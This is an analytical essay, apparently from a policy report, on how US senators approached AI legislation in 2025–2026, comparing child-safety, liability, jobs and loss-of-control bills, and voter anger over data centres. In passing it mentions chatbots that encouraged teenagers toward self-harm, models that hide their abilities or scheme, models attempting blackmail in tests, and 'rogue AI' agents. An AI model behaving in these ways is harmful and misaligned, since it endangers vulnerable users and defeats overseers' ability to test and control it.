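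The sceptic can also point to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which LegisLetter records as becoming law on 19 May 2025, three days before the House passed the moratorium. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Ted Cruz was its lead sponsor, and Trump signed it. Washington's deregulatory mood therefore did not stop Congress from restricting AI when members agreed it was doing harm, so advocates cannot blame that mood alone for the lack of a law on loss of control.

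### The chatbot hearing

On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. The committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), covers 102 minutes and lists three Republican and four Democratic senators as present.

Three parents testified. Megan Garcia's son Sewell, 14, had died by suicide after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, and Matthew Raine's son Adam, 16, had died by suicide after a long relationship with ChatGPT. The third parent, testifying as Jane Doe, said her son had survived but needed constant monitoring in a residential treatment centre. She was suing Character.AI, which argued that a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100.

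Nobody at the hearing mentioned extinction, superintelligence or people losing control of AI. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association did speak of "a crisis for our species", but he meant that children were replacing human relationships with chatbots.

The senators also explained the harm differently from the advocates. Hawley said that the companies knew exactly what their products were doing and continued for profit. Raine pointed out that ChatGPT would shut down conversations on some political subjects, so OpenAI could have made it do the same for suicide. Blumenthal compared chatbots to cars with defective brakes, and concluded from the witnesses' testimony that companies could build the safeguards if they chose to. The extinction argument starts from nearly the opposite claim, that developers cannot reliably control what they train, however hard they try. A senator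 could therefore have left the hearing furious with OpenAI but no closer to believing in loss of control. The two explanations also differ on whether lawsuits would help. The threat of a jury should make companies fix their products if Hawley is right, but it won't be enough if, as the advocates argue, nobody knows how to fix them.

The witnesses' proposed remedies were closer to those of extinction-risk advocates. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before companies release AI products to children. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, wanted mandatory testing and public reports of failures. Raine complained that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat its competitors. Extinction-risk advocates make similar complaints about the race to build AGI.

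Thirteen days after the hearing, Hawley introduced S. 2938, his own testing bill. The hearing probably wasn't the cause, since he and Blumenthal had proposed compulsory testing in 2023 and the bill would have done little for these families. It covers only the very largest models, while a company can run a companion chatbot on a much smaller one, and its list of adverse incidents doesn't include harm to children. Hawley responded directly to the hearing two days after it, when he demanded documents on chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

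### Support for the bills compared

Two bills on chatbots' harm to children are useful to compare with S. 2938. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, told the hearing he was preparing the first, the AI LEAD Act, and then introduced it with Hawley. It would let people sue AI companies in federal court, as they might sue the maker of a faulty appliance. A developer would be liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused harm, which could include emotional distress, according to Reason. The bill covers harm to anyone, but the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, cites the deaths of teenagers as the most alarming evidence that companies put speed before safety.

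The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that autumn, is much narrower. It would bar people under 18 from using companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or therapy. Companies would have to check users' ages and could face criminal fines if their chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations or pushed them towards self-harm. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026 (Newsmax, *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids*, 2026).

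The names of the cosponsors below come from PolicyRisk, LegisLetter and the reported text of the GUARD Act (U.S. Congress, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Cosponsors | Furthest point known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, S. 3062 | Keep minors off companion chatbots | 19 by May 2026 (13 Democrats, 6 Republicans) | Approved by committee, 22–0 |
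| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 | Make AI companies liable for harm | 4 by March 2026 (2 Republicans, 1 Democrat, 1 independent) | Introduced |
| S. 2938 | Test the largest models, including for loss of control | 2 by June 2026 (1 Democrat, 1 Republican) | Referred to committee |

The GUARD Act had almost ten times as many cosponsors as S. 2938, which is strong evidence that child safety was the more popular cause. But the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which senators filed on the same day as S. 2938 and Hawley also backed, gained only two more cosponsors than the testing bill, even though its sponsors could cite the parents' testimony. Concern for children did not bring many senators to a bill that would expose the whole AI industry to lawsuits, so part of the GUARD Act's advantage must come from how little of the industry it affects.

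Hawley and Blumenthal also both sit on Judiciary, which approved the GUARD Act, but not on Commerce, which held S. 2938. The Kids Online Safety Act is a fairer comparison with S. 2938, because it also went to Commerce and Blumenthal also led it. Commerce approved it unanimously in August 2026, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). It was one of four child-protection measures the committee advanced that day, some of them on AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The bill had a long head start, since the Senate had already passed a version of it 91 to 3. Even so, Cruz was plainly willing to let his committee regulate technology companies to protect children. He had also voted for the GUARD Act in Judiciary, while promoting a rival chatbot bill based on parent-managed accounts.

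The original draft of the GUARD Act would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, but the Senate committee softened that provision before approving the bill. The senators were reluctant to punish a risk even when the potential victims were children. A bill on extinction would face the same reluctance, because it would have to act on a risk before any harm occurred.

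All three senators behind S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn) also backed the GUARD Act. The GUARD Act's other 17 Senate backers had not joined S. 2938 by June 2026. Child safety may have interested senators in AI, but very few of them went on to take up loss of control.

### Jobs

Sanders is the clearest case of a senator whose interest in AI began with jobs. In October 2025, as the senior opposition member of the Senate's labour committee, he published a staff report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His staff used ChatGPT to produce the figure, so it is a poor forecast, but it does show which AI issue he wanted to talk about. The report's remedies included a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, neither of which would make a dangerous system easier to control.

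The next month Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI. Like S. 2938, it would have the government collect evidence about a feared harm before Congress decided what to do about it. Hawley may have doubted forecasts of mass unemployment as much as he later said he doubted forecasts of extinction, and still thought companies should have to report their layoffs.

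Worry about jobs can fully explain the layoffs bill but only partly explains S. 2938, because a senator who cared only about employment would have had no reason to want classified tests of whether a model hides its abilities. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed in 2026 is harder to interpret. Banning machines that match people at most tasks would protect jobs very effectively, but worry about jobs cannot explain that bill's other test, which is whether a system could disempower humanity.

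### Populism on the right and the left

Child safety and jobs each concern a particular harm, while populism gives a politician a reason to expect the worst from a small group of very rich people, whatever the danger. A populist can therefore easily add extinction to a list of complaints or drop it later.

Hawley's speech against transhumanism in September 2025 fits this description, and so does his closing statement at the chatbot hearing two weeks later, when he said the country would be ruled either by the people or by the corporations. Steve Bannon came to the subject in a similar way. His programme, *War Room*, had a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, years before the 2025 campaign, so Bannon did not need the Future of Life Institute to make him hostile to the technology. In October he signed the institute's superintelligence statement, which formally committed him to a prohibition. But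 people could sign it for reasons other than fear of extinction, and he later said that he and his allies were not doomers. His signature shows that he was willing to be seen with people who fear extinction, but it is weak evidence that he fears it himself.

Sanders made the populist argument from the left. He blamed the same owners as Bannon's conservatives did, but he feared for wages and democracy, while they feared for human nature and the family. Both could support a ban on superintelligence without agreeing about anything else, which made them valuable to the Future of Life Institute.

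Distrust of AI companies can also turn a politician against the extinction argument, because some of the best-known people making it run AI companies. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" and the July attack on Hugging Face. He suspected that company executives who had been warning about the end of the world and asking for regulation wanted to escape blame. According to MeriTalk, he objected that the executives also supported measures that would exempt them from antitrust law, let them collaborate with one another, and let them help write the rules.

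That answer matters to the advocates because rival companies that wanted to slow down together would have to agree on how fast each could go, and antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making such agreements. Someone who thought extinction was likely would probably accept the antitrust exemption to get a slowdown. Hawley cared more about making the companies pay for the damage their agents did and keeping them from coordinating.

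### Three accounts, tested on four senators

The rival explanation comes in three versions. Each predicts something different about how a legislator behaves.

| If extinction concern was ... | A legislator would ... | If a deal protected only children or jobs, the legislator would ... |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Add loss of control to a bill only where it cost nothing | Take it |
| Separate but smaller | Keep different bills for different dangers, and work harder on the other ones | Take it, and come back for the rest |
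| Joined with the other concerns | Put several dangers in one bill, blame the same people for all of them, and recruit allies from one cause to another | Resist it |

Blackburn fits the first version best, at least in 2025. In June she took a deal of this kind when she compromised with Cruz on the moratorium. At the chatbot hearing she attacked Meta for dismissing reports of sexual conversations between its chatbots and minors. A Meta spokesman had called the examples so manufactured that they were "hypothetical", and she replied that there was nothing hypothetical about a ruined child. Critics make a similar objection to the tests in which models attempt blackmail, and to extinction itself. Blackburn's reply works because the harm has already happened, so it would not help an advocate warning of future harm.

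She did later cosponsor S. 2938, but she cosponsored the AI LEAD Act on the same day, just after releasing her own large draft on AI. She was probably signing on to several bills that overlapped with her draft, so it is hard to attribute her support for S. 2938 to the argument about loss of control.

The second version fits Blumenthal better. At the hearing he mentioned the broad AI framework that he and Hawley had written because of "a whole range of dangers", then said that what the parents described "demands action on its own as a separate issue". He had been warning about uncontrollable systems since 2023 and kept pressing for S. 2938, but he had also spent over three years on the Kids Online Safety Act. He kept working on both bills after the Hugging Face attack. At the September 2026 hearing on rogue AI, he dismissed the White House's "morally binding" accord with AI companies because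 a company could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Sanders fits the populism explanation. His bill to halt data-centre construction covered extinction, unemployment and electricity prices, and he blamed all three on the same few owners. He also built a second bill around extinction, which he would have had no reason to do if he had raised the risk only for effect. He enlisted Greg Casar in the cause and invited colleagues to Hinton's briefing.

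Hawley is the hardest to classify. S. 2938 treats scheming AI and damaged labour markets as two kinds of adverse incident, which looks like the third version. But in September 2026, when the danger had become vivid and he could have cited it, he set extinction aside and talked about liability. The simplest explanation is that he accepted half of the advocates' argument. He believes that companies can lose control of AI systems, and held a hearing about it, but he has not accepted that the result could be extinction. He treats loss of control as a product defect for which somebody should pay. This was still unusual for a Republican. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described him as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

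These four are a poor sample of Congress because they were among its most active members on AI. The first version is the natural assumption for the many senators who backed only a children's bill. Some of them may have worried privately about losing control of AI, but the bills they supported show no sign of it.

### What voters objected to in November 2026

Members of Congress also respond to constituents, and the 2026 midterm elections provide evidence of what constituents cared about. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The poll also found that 76% opposed a new data centre in their own community. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that local resolutions to halt construction won overwhelmingly.

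A little over half is a modest result for data centres compared with other issues. CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters chose their most important issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

People opposed data centres mostly for local and material reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes polling from earlier in the year, which found that people worried about the environment and the use of resources, although more of them thought data centres would help local tax revenue than hurt it. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after a campaign that attacked his opponent, Jon Husted, for supporting tax breaks for developers. A person can vote against a data centre because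 it is noisy or might raise their electricity bill, without having an opinion about AI.

Electricity bills were already influencing votes in 2025. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reported that power costs were a key issue in that November's elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia. In Georgia, where a typical household's monthly power bill had reached $175 after six increases in two years, Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities. Analysts attributed rising bills to several causes, including grid modernisation, but data centres were the easiest to campaign against.

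Nazzaro and Frazin date the Democrats' agreement on the issue to about a year before the midterms. That timing fits Sanders's data-centre bill, which he introduced in March 2026, but not S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced before the 2025 elections. S. 2938 also would not stop anyone from building a data centre.

Republicans also changed position, but later. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had called his state the future centre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on building them. His reversal is a good example of a politician responding to voters' anger about AI, and nothing in it suggests that he had thought about extinction.

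Some midterm voters may have feared losing control of AI. CBS's exit polls found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose data centres near them, but the published results do not break down which harms they had in mind. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on superintelligence also suggests that many people support caution when asked. But agreeing with a pollster is much easier than voting on the issue, and a member of Congress who studied the midterm results would have concluded that electricity prices, jobs and corruption were the issues that won votes.

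### Whether advocates should want the coalition

Some advocates welcome allies with other motives. After the chatbot hearing, IAPP reported that children's online safety campaigners and AI safety groups were finding more common ground. The Future of Life Institute has gone furthest, with a statement that both Bannon and Susan Rice could sign. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin after the midterms that data centres stood for people's fear of losing their jobs, rising energy prices and corrupt "Big Tech oligarchs". His list did not include loss of control, which his organisation also campaigns on.

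The argument for this approach is that the same remedies can address different concerns. Testing before release could catch both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that hides its abilities, if the law covers both. After the midterms, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, proposed a plan that combined liability rules, mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau and colleagues). A legislator could support the whole plan to get any one of these measures.

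ControlAI refuses to work this way. Its rule is not to back measures unrelated to extinction, which excludes both data-centre moratoriums and the deregulation of AI development, so it turns away possible allies on both sides. It argues that preventing extinction requires stopping everyone from building superintelligence, including foreign governments and groups that answer to no government. Halting data-centre construction in Ohio would leave most of them free to continue. ControlAI did support the AI Kill Switch Act, which falls far short of a ban, so its rule allows partial measures that address the danger.

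The record in Congress partly supports ControlAI's caution. Legislators can satisfy an angry coalition by passing its most popular part, and rules that keep teenagers away from companion chatbots would leave the development of superintelligence untouched. Blackburn's compromise in June 2025 shows how such a bargain might go badly. But ControlAI's staff had briefed few members of Congress by spring 2026, while nearly every office had already heard, without their help, from people angry about children, jobs and electricity bills. Refusing to use that anger keeps ControlAI's request clear, but ControlAI then has to persuade members one at a time.
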